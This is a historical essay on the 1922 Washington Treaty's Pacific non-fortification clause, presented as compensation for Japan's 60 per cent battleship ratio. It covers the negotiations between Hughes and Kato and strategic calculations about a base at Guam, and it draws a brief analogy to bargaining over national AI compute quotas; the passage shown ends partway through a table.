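# The Pacific non-fortification clause of 1922 as compensation for Japan's smaller fleet, and what could compensate a state for a smaller AI compute quota

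## What did the non-fortification clause say, and what settlement was it part of?

The non-fortification clause is Article XIX of the Five-Power Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. Under the clause, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave the fortifications and naval bases on most of their Pacific islands as they stood on that day. The rest of the treaty limited warships, allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan's navy had wanted a larger share, and Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked for the freeze on bases while the Americans were pressing him to accept the smaller one. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Tadashi Nakatani, 2021), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the clause as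 compensation for Japan's lower ratio.

A side-payment is something of value that one party gives on one issue to win another's consent on a different issue. Article XIX fits the term a little loosely, because bases and battleships both count towards naval strength. But the ratio of ships did not move in Japan's favour, so whatever Japan gained came from the terms on the islands.

A similar exchange may one day matter for artificial intelligence. Developers train and run AI models using compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. If states agreed to cap total compute, each would hold a compute quota, meaning its permitted share, and some would have smaller quotas than their rivals. Those states might accept less in return for restraints on what the larger holders may build or do, security guarantees, or rights of access to computing power or models that other states hold. How far 1922 offers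 a guide depends on whether the non-fortification clause really secured Japan's consent, and on why Japan later decided the bargain was no longer worth keeping.

### Why the powers met in Washington

After the First World War ended in 1918, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) counted fifteen American capital ships under construction and fourteen Japanese ones under construction or ready to start. Britain was preparing four more, each approaching 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million. New ships made older ones obsolete and rivals responded with bigger ones. Salmond saw no natural end to the spending, and he judged the treaty's main purpose to be financial.

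Japan felt the cost most. According to *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History, 1922), an essay from April 1922, it had been spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States spent less than a tenth. The Japanese figure may be too high, but nobody doubted that Japan's treasury was under more strain. The American difficulty was political. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a short history for the US Navy, describes a country in a deep postwar recession whose voters wanted less military spending. The new president, Warren Harding, saw an advantage in cutting it.

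Nine governments came to Washington on 12 November 1921. Five of them dealt with warships, while Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal joined only for the discussion of the Pacific and East Asia. The opening speeches by Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, show that the conference paired the two subjects because settling disputes in the region would support an agreement on arms. Unusually for an opening session, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, read out a detailed plan naming the ships that each navy should destroy.

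Hughes proposed that the three largest navies stop building capital ships for at least ten years. The United States would scrap thirty, including fifteen still under construction on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Japan would cancel eight ships it had not yet begun and scrap seventeen others, old and new, totaling about 449,000 tons. Hughes wanted the remaining fleets to reflect existing strength, with some credit for partly built ships. He reasoned that any nation could find grounds for competing, and that others would claim the right to match whatever it did.

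### What 5:5:3 meant

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, the heaviest class of gun-armed warship and the core of a battle fleet. For ships built in future, the treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922) counted any warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than eight inches in calibre. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than sixteen inches. Tonnage meant "standard displacement", the weight of a ship crewed and equipped for war but without its fuel or reserve boiler water.

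The 5:5:3 ratio comes from Article IV, which capped the capital-ship tonnage each power could reach as it replaced old ships. The fleets did not start exactly at those caps.

| | Ships kept in 1922 | Tons kept in 1922 | Ceiling in tons | Ships expected by 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |

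Japan's ceiling of 315,000 tons was 60 per cent of 525,000, so people also wrote the ratio as 10:10:6 or called it "60 per cent". Japan's fleet started at 60 per cent of the American fleet but nearer 52 per cent of the British, because Britain kept more old ships, and it would reach 60 per cent of the British fleet only as ships were replaced. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. Many histories round the large ceilings to 500,000 and 300,000 tons, as Somogyi and Blanton do, but the treaty's figures are 525,000 and 315,000.

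The delegates based the shares on a rough estimate of the navies as they stood in 1921, and made those proportions permanent. Salmond pointed out that they could instead have divided the tonnage by need, which would have favoured Britain with its scattered empire, or by ability to pay, which would have favoured the United States. The principle they chose was awkward for a rising power because it turned a temporary lag into a rule. Japan also disputed the estimate, claiming that a fair count entitled it to 70 per cent.

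The ratio covered only part of each navy. The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers in the same proportion, at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. It limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and it set no limit on the size or number of destroyers and submarines. Hughes had proposed total tonnage ceilings for all of these types, but the conference could agree on them only for carriers.

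### The islands that Article XIX covered

Article XIX has a separate paragraph for each of the three powers. The paragraphs for the United States and Britain freeze a whole class of possessions and then list exceptions, while Japan's names the islands one by one.

The American paragraph covered every Pacific island that the United States held or might later acquire, except Hawaii and islands close to the coasts of the mainland United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. The Alaskan exception did not include the Aleutians, the chain that runs west from Alaska towards Asia, so the freeze applied to them. The most important places were further south. Press Association's *Arms Conference*, a cable sent from Washington a week before the signing, named only two American possessions on the list, Guam and the Philippines.

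Britain's paragraph covered Hong Kong and Britain's island possessions in the Pacific east of 110° east longitude. It excluded islands close to the Canadian coast, Australia and its territories, and New Zealand. Salmond told New Zealand's parliament that the freeze did apply to two of the country's dependencies, the Cook Islands and Western Samoa. The choice of meridian settled the largest British question in the region, whether Britain could build a main fleet base at Singapore. The treaty allowed it because Singapore lies near 104° east, about six degrees west of the line.

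Japan agreed to freeze fortifications and naval bases in the Kurile Islands, which stretch north-east towards Kamchatka, and the Bonin Islands, south of Tokyo. The freeze also covered Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo Islands (now usually called the Ryukyus, which include Okinawa), Formosa (now Taiwan) and the nearby Pescadores, all to the south-west. It would apply to any Pacific islands Japan acquired later. The list omits Japan's four main islands, where its principal dockyards were. It also omits the former German islands north of the equator that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate, but the mandate already required Japan to leave those unfortified.

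The clause therefore bound Japan as well, and the obligation had some substance. Formosa lies only a couple of hundred miles north of Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, so a large new Japanese base on Formosa would have threatened Manila directly. But although both countries made the same promise, it restricted the United States more. The Japanese islands on the list were outer defenses for home islands that Japan could still fortify, while the American islands on the list were the only places in the western Pacific where the United States could have based a fleet.

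### What "status quo" forbade

The three powers promised to maintain the "status quo" on the listed islands, and the drafters defined the phrase, which could otherwise have led to long disputes. No power could establish new fortifications or naval bases there, increase the existing facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces, or add to the coast defences. The limit on repair facilities would rule out adding a dry dock or enlarging a repair yard in a port that already had such facilities.

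Article XIX allowed forts and yards that stood in February 1922 to remain, and their owners could repair or replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was customary in peacetime. The limits of this exception were unclear, because a replacement gun is usually better than the old one and the treaty gave no test for telling maintenance from improvement. The treaty also had no provision for inspecting the islands. Article XIX did not limit the number of ships or troops stationed there, and it did not mention aircraft or commercial harbours.

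According to Salmond, the clause was meant to stop any of the three powers from building bases that would reduce the "effective distance" between itself and the others' territories. A dockyard with fuel and workshops could make the same stretch of ocean much easier for a fleet to cross.

Honolulu is 3,343 nautical miles from Tokyo and 4,599 from Manila (State of Hawaii, 2024). Guam lies near the direct line from Honolulu to Manila, about 3,300 nautical miles west of Honolulu and roughly 1,400 from both Manila and Tokyo. An American fleet working from a fully equipped Guam would therefore have started less than half as far from Japan as one working from Hawaii, where the United States already had a powerful base and could keep enlarging it. The islands of Japan's mandate also nearly surrounded Guam, so controlling it would have helped the United States break through that screen of islands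 or helped Japan complete it.

Historians do not all read the clause as a gain for Japan. Somogyi and Blanton treat Article XIX as upholding American and British supremacy, and they write that Japan bitterly opposed the treaty's restrictions and had to give way. That fairly describes how many Japanese officers felt about the ratio, but it does not fit the freeze on bases well. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting in Washington at which an American diplomat read extracts from the conference's unpublished minutes. The extracts show Kato asking for the freeze in December 1921. The diplomat who had searched the minutes concluded that Japan earnestly desired it and that the United States agreed largely as a concession.

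### How long the bargain would last

Article XIX had no term of its own and lasted as long as the rest of the treaty, which took effect on 17 August 1923, the ratification date given in the British Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The treaty would remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. A government that wanted it to end then had to give notice by the end of 1934. If none did, the treaty would continue until two years after a government gave notice.

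If any one power gave notice to terminate the treaty, it ended for all five. France or Italy, which had made no promise about Pacific islands, could therefore have ended the promises made by Japan, Britain and the United States. No government could keep the freeze without the ratio, or the ratio without the freeze, unless the others agreed to a new treaty.

The terms could also be reopened or suspended before 1936. A power that believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference to reconsider them, though amendment needed mutual agreement. The United States was to arrange another conference after eight years to take account of technical change. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations, including Article XIX, for the duration of the fighting if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. This weakened the clause less than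 one might expect, because a major dockyard takes years to build, and a country that starts after war breaks out may well finish too late.

### The treaties around it

On 13 December 1921, two months before the naval treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, also known as *The Pacific Treaty* (1921). They agreed to respect one another's rights in their Pacific island possessions. If any of them had a dispute over those rights that diplomacy could not settle and that threatened their good relations, they would invite the others to a joint conference. If an outside power threatened the islands by aggressive action, the four would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do, jointly or separately. The treaty would last ten years from taking effect, and after that any party could leave on twelve months' notice.

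Harding (1922), in *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties Negotiated*, assured senators that the pact carried no commitment to armed force and no written or moral duty to join in another country's defence. It still met the only serious opposition that any of the Washington treaties faced in the Senate, which approved it by 67 votes to 27.

The pact also involved a loss for Japan, because it ended the Anglo-Japanese Alliance when it took effect. That alliance had obliged Britain and Japan to give each other military support in certain cases. In place of a twenty-year alliance with the world's largest naval power, Japan now had a promise of respect and consultation from Britain, the United States and France. The Japanese government did not want the new pact to treat its homeland as one more island possession. The US State Department's *Agreement between the United States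 of America, the British Empire, France* (1922) therefore limited the Japanese territory covered by the pact to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the mandated islands. The pact did not cover the Kuriles, the Bonins or the Loochoos, where Article XIX froze fortifications.

The conference also produced a Nine-Power Treaty, in which the eight signatories other than China promised to respect China's independence and territory. In a separate agreement, Japan gave up the former German leasehold it had held in the Chinese province of Shantung since 1914.

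Harding told the Senate that the treaties were closely related "though not interdependent", and legally he was right, since each had its own parties and term. But the negotiators had treated them as a package. According to the minutes in Pell's record, Hughes told Kato that the United States could consider a freeze on bases only if Japan also accepted the Four-Power Treaty and the American plan for the fleets. At the same meeting in 1936, the American negotiator Norman Davis still described the fortifications clause as one link in a chain, and he saw no reason to renew it by itself once Japan had broken the others.

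## Why did Japan's navy want 70 per cent, and what did bases have to do with it?

Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent because it expected to fight near home against an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific to attack. Its planners assumed that such a fleet would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than theirs to win. If Japan had 70 per cent of America's capital-ship tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong, well above it. *From Washington to London* (Asada, 1993) traces this doctrine to 1907, when Japan's leaders approved an Imperial National Defence Policy.

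An attacker with exactly 50 per cent more ships faces a defender with two-thirds of its strength, so the premise puts the dividing line at 66.7 per cent. By the Japanese navy's own rule, Japan's treaty ceiling was 35,000 tons too low, which equals one battleship of the largest size allowed. A ratio of 70 per cent would have put the ceiling one and a half such ships higher. The dispute over this seemingly small difference lasted a month, and Asada writes that Japanese officers saw it as the difference between victory and defeat. War games and manoeuvres had made the 70 per cent figure almost an obsession. In July 1921 the navy's committee on arms limitation told Kato Tomosaburo, then navy minister, that Japan "absolutely" needed 70 per cent or more.

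Under the plans the officers drew up in 1918, Japan would first capture the American base on Luzon. Its fleet would then meet the approaching American fleet in the western Pacific and destroy it in a single battle, as Japan had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905.

At Washington the Japanese also based their case for 70 per cent on the ships they already had. *Japan's Pacific Policy* (Kawakami, 1922), by a journalist who reported on the conference for American newspapers, reprints a Tokyo newspaper's figures comparing the two fleets in six ways, with and without older ships and ships under construction. Japan's share ranged from 61 to 83 per cent of the American fleet and averaged about 70. By Hughes's method of counting, Japan's share was nearer 50 than 60 per cent.

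Kato had told the press that Japan's geographical position justified slightly more than 60 per cent. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram of November 1921, Hughes insisted on existing strength as the basis for the ratio and treated any appeal to national needs as virtually a rejection of his whole plan. That ruled out adjusting the ratio for geography, but a limit on bases could still take geography into account.

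### The American calculation

American officers reasoned in much the same way. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the chief of naval operations, said that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan, which is the same 50 per cent margin. According to William Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, he wanted the margin to make up for inadequate bases in the Pacific. Coontz applied the same ratio in reverse to the Atlantic, where the United States would be defending against Britain. He thought a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's could stop the British from using their bases on the American side. That was a larger share than the 60 per cent Hughes offered Japan to defend itself in the Pacific.

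Some American admirals favored a ratio higher than three to two. When the State Department asked for advice before the conference, the General Board, the navy secretary's panel of senior advisers, wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's.

According to Asada, the Japanese had fairly accurate information about American war plans by 1917, and in October 1920 they obtained a copy of a confidential plan for an offensive across the Pacific. From these reports the Naval General Staff concluded that the Americans needed an advantage of at least three to two. Since the 70 per cent doctrine was already more than a decade old, the reports can only have confirmed it. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and a determined opponent of 60 per cent, thought it natural that the two navies' calculations agreed. Planners who started from the same premises and reliable data would reach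 the same conclusions, he said, and that was why one side pressed for 60 and the other for 70.

### Seven thousand miles from home

The central difficulty in Plan Orange, the American plan for war with Japan, was supply. The fleet would have to travel about 7,000 miles to the Philippines, but Goldstein and Maurer's volume shows that in 1919 its support was secure only as far as Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The navy had never received enough money for a main base further west.

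A warship becomes less effective the longer it operates far from a dockyard. It uses up fuel and food, its machinery wears, and marine growth on its hull slows it down. *Ships Count*, a 1936 U.S. Naval Institute article, argues that even a fleet resupplied at sea could operate only at constantly reduced efficiency. Battle damage makes this worse, because a ship that a nearby dock could repair in a few weeks may instead have to cross an ocean, if it can still make the voyage.

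By 1920, the United States was in some ways better placed to send a fleet across the Pacific. The Panama Canal was open, the fleet was changing from coal to oil, and the country had many more merchant ships to carry supplies. Even Japan's unfortified mandated islands were useful to American planners, since an advancing fleet might capture them as stopping places.

The Orange plan of 1920 therefore had three stages. The fleet would gather at Hawaii while American forces held the eastern Pacific. It would then take the Marshall and Caroline Islands, both under Japanese mandate. Finally, it would win control of the waters around Japan and blockade the country. The planners expected Guam and the Philippines to fall long before the fleet arrived.

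### The base at Guam

A strong base at Guam would have changed this plan, and American officers had wanted one for years. A report by the Joint Board, Army and Naval War Colleges (1913) mapped the fixed defences it proposed for the island. According to the Rangitikei Advocate's *America's Pacific Defences* (1920), the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, urged a congressional committee in March 1920 to make Guam "an American Heligoland", after Germany's fortified island in the North Sea.

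That year the Joint Board, which coordinated army and navy plans, recommended making Guam a main fortified base overseas. It believed that if Guam were secure, American forces in the Philippines could deter an attack there. But in July 1920 it gave first priority to a fleet base in Hawaii, second to smaller bases at Guam and at Cavite in Manila Bay, and third to a full fleet base at Guam.

In 1921 the great base at Guam was still a plan that Congress had not funded, but the Japanese took it seriously. Kawakami asked his American readers to imagine two heavily fortified Japanese islands with magnificent naval bases about 1,300 miles from California, and to consider whether their own experts would respond by building ships. He wrote that Japan sincerely feared the American navy as things stood, and that it would make "a great difference" if America had no such base in the western Pacific.

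The possible exchange was public a month before the conference opened. A London cable of October 1921, printed in Papers Past's *The Pacific*, described an American plan of 1920 to make Guam "a second Rosyth", after the British fleet's dockyard in Scotland. The cable also reported a suggestion that Japan would be ready to limit arms if the United States promised not to turn Guam and Manila into naval bases.

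The British naval writer Hector Bywater had already considered how a war between the United States and Japan would go with and without a fortified base at Guam. The New Zealand Herald's *Strategy in the Pacific* (1921) summarised his two scenarios, both beginning in 1922, when the American and Japanese fleets would stand at about five to three. With Guam unfortified, Japan took Guam and the Philippines within a fortnight, the Americans struggled to keep a fleet in the western Pacific, and the result was stalemate. With Guam fortified, the American fleet could reach it and threaten Japan's communications with the Philippines, so Japan had to abandon the Philippines or fight for command of the sea.

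Bywater had to guess, as anyone would have, but he kept the fleets the same and changed only the base. The newspaper concluded that the five-three ratio "must be discounted at Guam" and discounted further at Manila.

### Turning bases into ships

Suppose the American fleet has ten units to Japan's six, and a lack of bases reduces its strength by 10 per cent by the time it fights. It then has the strength of nine units, which is 1.5 times Japan's six and exactly the margin that the Japanese thought an attacker needed. If the loss is one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent, the American fleet has the strength of 8.57 units, or 1.43 times Japan's six. A full-strength fleet of ten would have the same advantage over seven, so a loss of that size would be worth as much to Japan as the extra ten points of ratio.

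American officers used a rule of thumb that a force lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, according to Zimm's 2009 article *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*. The causes included poor maintenance, fouled hulls, lower morale and enemy attacks on the way. Zimm puts the loss in the western Pacific at 30 per cent. The two fleets would then be equal at a ratio of 10:7, but the Americans would still lead by seven to six at 10:6.

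Zimm uses the rule to explain how Americans saw the treaty ratios, but does not say when it came into use. Coontz's three-to-two requirement of February 1920 is therefore firmer evidence of what planners believed before the conference. The rule was also ambiguous about whether each loss came off the original strength or off what remained. The difference is small over 3,000 miles, where an American lead of 10:6 falls to 1.17:1 by the first method and 1.22:1 by the second.

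The table applies the rule to the distances between Honolulu, Guam, Tokyo and Manila, with each loss calculated from the original strength. A figure above 1 means the American fleet arrives stronger than Japan's.

| American base and destination | Nautical miles | Strength left | Against a Japanese fleet of 70 per cent | Against a Japanese fleet of 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0 | 100% | 1.43 | 1.67 |
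| Guam to Tokyo | about 1,400 | 86% | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| Honolulu to Tokyo | 3,343 | 67% | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Honolulu to Manila | 4,599 | 54% | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Japan does better with 60 per cent and no American base at Guam than with 70 per cent and a finished base there. Near Tokyo, the American advantage is 1.11 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. By this calculation, the freeze on fortifications was worth more to Japan than the extra ships it had asked for.

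That result depends heavily on the rate of loss. If a fleet lost only 5 per cent of its strength per 1,000 miles, the American advantage would be 1.39 with Japan at 60 per cent and no base at Guam, and 1.33 with Japan at 70 per cent and a base there, so Japan should have preferred the extra ships. The two bargains are equal at a loss of about 6.7 per cent per 1,000 miles, and nobody had measured the true figure in a war between modern fleets. The rule also cannot hold at every distance, because it would leave a fleet 7,000 miles from its base with only 30 per cent of its strength.

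The comparison also assumes that the United States would have built the base. If Congress had kept refusing to fund it, Guam would have stayed unfortified anyway, and 70 per cent would have been better for Japan than 60. The freeze added the assurance that Congress could not change its mind while the treaty lasted.

Deducting a loss for distance and then comparing the result with the 50 per cent premise may also count the same handicap twice. A fleet that left Honolulu with a 50 per cent superiority and lost a tenth of its strength every 1,000 miles would be almost exactly equal to the defenders when it reached Tokyo. Coontz, too, gave poor bases as his reason for wanting a ratio of three to two. If the premise already allowed for the voyage from Hawaii, the further deduction of 10 or 14 per cent is a mistake, and 10:6 still gave the Americans more than the margin they needed, even with fortifications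 on the islands frozen.

The freeze would still have been valuable to Japan, because it kept the margin the Americans needed from falling. With a working base at Guam, they could have managed with a margin of less than 50 per cent, and then even a Japanese fleet of 70 per cent might have been too small. The safest reading is probably that the value of any Japanese ratio depended on whether the base existed, though no exact tonnage was equivalent to Guam. Kato Tomosaburo seems to have agreed, since Asada reports that he thought the American bases in Guam and the Philippines mattered more than fine bargaining over the ratio.

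Some contemporaries went further and denied that ships and bases were interchangeable at all. According to the April 1922 essay reproduced by Teaching American History, without a base in the Far East the American fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, whatever its size. Time magazine put the safe operating radius at 2,500 miles from base. Guam lies beyond both limits. If there was such a limit, a few more battleships on either side would have made no difference beyond it until the Americans gained a base. This argument is overstated, since the Orange planners meant to seize bases as they advanced, but it explains why a strategist might care more about one island than about ten percentage points in the fleet ratio.

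### What a limit on bases could not replace

Japan could have sent extra battleships wherever it needed them, but the freeze on bases helped only against an enemy that had to fight far from home and still needed a fixed base to do so. A navy that could bring its repair facilities with it would escape part of the handicap, and after 1922 American planners began designing floating dry docks for that purpose. Japan would also have controlled the extra ships itself, whereas the freeze depended on other countries keeping a promise not to build.

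The freeze on fortifying bases such as Guam also could not satisfy a claim to equal rank. Kato Kanji held that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to a fleet as large as any other country's, so he considered 70 per cent already a concession.

The most awkward difference between having more battleships and facing fewer American bases was the effect on timing. According to Asada, Kato Kanji had concluded from the First World War that Japan must force a decisive battle early, before American industry could turn its wealth into ships. More battleships would have helped Japan win that battle, but a lack of American bases was more likely to delay it, because the American fleet would have to advance in stages. The 1922 essay put the time needed to regain a Far Eastern base at about three years.

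Japan was badly placed to use those years. Kawakami wrote that Japan consumed about 1.3 million tons of steel and pig iron, but that its own ore, including Korea's, yielded only about 160,000 tons of pig iron. He also quoted the financier Count Shibusawa, who thought that in a war America could stay at home and wait for Japan's resources to run out, without sending a single fleet to the Orient.

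## How was the clause negotiated?

The plan that Hughes read out on 12 November 1921 dealt only with ships. Kato Tomosaburo thought islands and bases were more important than the exact ratio, and he raised them on 1 December. The three governments then took two months to agree on a freeze and on the islands it would cover.

Under Hughes's plan, the United States would have kept 18 capital ships of 500,650 tons, the British Empire 22 of 604,450 and Japan ten of 299,700, according to the text Kawakami reprints. Japan would have had 59.9 per cent of the American tonnage from the start. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap several ships, including its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which he listed as launched but not finished. Goldstein and Maurer's volume describes the *Mutsu* as the largest battleship in the world.

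At the next plenary session, Kato accepted the plan "in principle" and promised a sweeping reduction, but said that Japan would propose some changes because a nation needed whatever arms were essential to its security. He added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the American or British one, a statement The Spectator (1921) reported in Britain that week.

Kato conceded a good deal in this first reply. He had publicly given up any claim to equality before the bargaining began. As Kawakami explains, accepting the plan in principle also meant accepting that each navy's share should depend on its existing strength. Kato could still dispute how the Americans had measured that strength or ask for something other than ships, and he tried both.

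### The two Katos

Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes Kato as "dumbfounded" by Hughes's speech but immediately convinced that Japan had no choice except to accept. He had designed Japan's programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and was the first to see that the country could not afford it. In February 1919 he told a budget committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He believed that a country's real strength lay in its industry and trade, and that defending Japan meant above all avoiding war with America through diplomacy.

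Prime Minister Hara Kei had sent Kato to Washington because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy. Hara was a strong leader, but an assassin killed him eight days before the conference opened. Kato therefore had great authority over his officers but a weak government behind him.

Kato Kanji, chief naval expert to Kato Tomosaburo, believed that the United States was dictating an "unequal treaty" and wanted to replace Japan's supremacy in the Far East with its own. He was angry that the British sided with the Americans. Kato Tomosaburo telegraphed Tokyo that this Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy.

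For the first two weeks the delegation nevertheless asked for what Kato Kanji wanted: a ratio of at least 70 per cent, permission to keep the *Mutsu*, and equality in aircraft carriers. Naval experts from both sides met to compare the fleets and soon reached an impasse. They agreed on the sums but not on which ships to include, because the Americans gave partial credit for unfinished ships and the Japanese wanted to count only ships afloat. On 29 November Kato Kanji told an interviewer that 70 per cent was the minimum for Japan's safety. Another delegate, Prince Tokugawa Iesato, had to explain that the admiral was speaking only for himself.

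Kato Kanji also tried to bypass his chief. According to Asada, he ordered the delegation's telegraph officer to send the Naval General Staff a dissenting message that his confidant, Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa, had drafted. The message had little effect because the older Kato had already won the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo Heihachiro through a private channel to the vice-minister of the navy. Togo was the victor of Tsushima, and few officers would openly defy his opinion. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

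The dispute affects how to read what Kato Tomosaburo told Hughes. Kawakami wrote that the Japanese in Washington considered it an open secret that Kato personally favoured accepting the American plan unchanged. So when Kato spoke of his difficulties, he was mostly describing other people's objections. Those objections were real, and some came from people who worked for him.

### Hughes's first idea

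Kato first suggested a freeze on 1 December in a private talk with Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation. Britain was still Japan's ally. Pell, the American diplomat who searched the conference records in 1936, could not find minutes of that talk. He did find minutes of Hughes's remarks the same day and of a meeting between Hughes, Balfour and Kato on 2 December, and he copied long extracts from both into his memorandum.

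Hughes did not like the idea at first. Kato had stressed how strongly the Japanese army and navy would oppose the American plan, and Hughes replied that military opinion reached Congress and the press in the United States, too. He thought the American people would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over fortifying their own possessions. He also distinguished a naval base, which might serve an attack, from fortifications that only defended a place.

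He then offered an alternative, which he called purely personal because he had not shown it to President Harding or the other American delegates. The United States and Japan would both remain free to fortify their Pacific islands, but either would first have to notify the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement. Hughes gave the example of Guam. If the American public insisted on fortifying it, Japan could end the treaty and build as many ships as it liked.

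This would have suited American politics very well. Congress would have kept its freedom, and an administration that wanted to save the naval treaty would have had a good reason to ask Congress not to use that freedom. Japan would also have had some protection, because it would have learned of a new base before work started and could have begun building ships before the base was ready.

Japan would have found its remedy hard to use. If it denounced the treaty, the United States would also be free to build, and Kato had already told the Diet that Japan could not keep up. Kawakami had made a similar point in November, when he wrote that a country with unlimited money and materials could scrap half a million tons of warships one day and begin a gigantic programme the next. Japan could not do the same because it had to import most of its steel. A new naval race would therefore have frightened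 Japan more than the United States, and Japan might have put up with a fortified Guam rather than denounce the treaty.

Hughes's plan would also have made the treaty fragile, because a single vote in Congress to fortify Guam could have ended the limits on battleships, including Britain's, although Britain had no part in the dispute. The final Article XIX instead forbade new forts outright and did not make building one an automatic ground for leaving the treaty.

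### Kato's request

On 2 December Kato put his case to Hughes directly. He still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but he did not want to reargue the technical question because he thought it would lead nowhere. If Japan conceded 60 per cent, he asked Hughes, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" If he could not satisfy them, he said, the concession would rankle and damage the good feeling between the two countries that a settlement was supposed to create.

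The *Mutsu* made this harder. Kato said that the ship had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service two days earlier. Scrapping it would be very unpopular. *The Naval Ratio*, a press cable from Washington dated 19 November 1921, reported that Japanese newspapers had been claiming for a fortnight that the navy had already commissioned the ship. By Kato's account, these claims were slightly premature, and the *Mutsu* was not yet in commission when Hughes made his speech.

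Kato then mentioned two things that would help him, the proposed Four-Power Treaty and an agreement to keep fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific as they were. He wanted the agreement because every report of new works on the American islands caused alarm in Japan. He asked the United States not to increase its fortifications or bases at Guam, in the Philippines or in Hawaii. In return, Japan would not fortify the "four islands" he had named to Balfour. The minutes list only three names, Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima.

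Kato said that even with the freeze, he would have considerable difficulty in accepting 60 per cent. But the request had changed the negotiation, because he was now discussing the terms on which Japan might take the lower figure.

Within a day, Hughes had changed his position considerably. He was prepared to consider a freeze on fortifications, provided that Japan accepted both the Four-Power Treaty and the American plan for the fleets. He said that the United States had already made important concessions in its naval proposal and could not keep making more. He also wanted the limit on fortifications to be a mutual commitment among all the parties to the Four-Power Treaty.

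These conditions were not equally demanding. Kato had just said that the Four-Power Treaty would be a great help to him, so accepting it required little beyond what he had already decided to concede. His main concession was accepting the American plan for the fleets, since it meant a 60 per cent ratio. The last condition would have bound France, which joined the Four-Power Treaty, but Hughes did not insist on it. According to the Press Association cable, Article XIX as finally agreed did not cover French and Dutch islands in the Pacific.

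### The agreement of 15 December

Kato needed new instructions, and for more than a week the newspapers had only rumours to report. The Hokitika Guardian (1921) carried a report from Tokyo, dated 6 December, that the government's diplomatic advisory council had approved the 5:5:3 ratio. Hughes knew more than the reporters because American codebreakers were deciphering Japanese telegrams.

On 10 December Kato told Hughes and Balfour that Japan would accept 60 per cent in exchange for the freeze, and that it wanted to keep the *Mutsu*. The three men spent the next few days working out the terms on which Japan could keep the ship. A cable of 14 December, also headed *The Naval Ratio*, reported that Japan's acceptance of the ratio had been "unconditional", with only an earnest plea for the *Mutsu*. The cable was wrong about the freeze, which Kato had tied to the ratio on 2 December and again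 on the 10th. It may have been right that the *Mutsu* was a request in addition to the bargain.

Hughes announced the result on 15 December, two days after the Four-Power Treaty was signed. Japan accepted the 5:5:3 ratio, and the three powers agreed to keep fortifications and naval bases "in the Pacific region, including Hongkong" as they were. The exceptions were Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand, the coasts of the United States and Canada, and "the islands composing Japan proper".

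The United States had conceded the freeze at Guam and in the Philippines, and Hughes had dropped his distinction between bases and purely defensive works. Britain had added Hong Kong. Japan had given up its demand for 70 per cent and, as the announcement shows, its request about Hawaii. According to the minutes, Kato made that request on 2 December. Kawakami, who wrote without the minutes, supposed that Kato knew American feeling too well to raise Hawaii at all.

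Hawaii's exclusion from the clause was a substantial loss for Japan, because the United States could go on enlarging Pearl Harbor, its one strong base in the Pacific. Kawakami regretted that the United States had not voluntarily stopped work there.

### What it cost to keep the *Mutsu*

Japan kept the *Mutsu* by offering to scrap an older battleship, the *Settsu*, which Hughes would have let it keep. The number of Japanese ships stayed at ten, but one was now much newer and more powerful. Hughes insisted that the other two navies receive something to match.

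| | What changed | Ships | Tons in Hughes's plan | Tons agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Keeps the *Mutsu*, scraps the *Settsu* | 10 | 299,700 | 313,300 |
| United States | Finishes the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, scraps the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota* | 18 | 500,650 | 525,850 |
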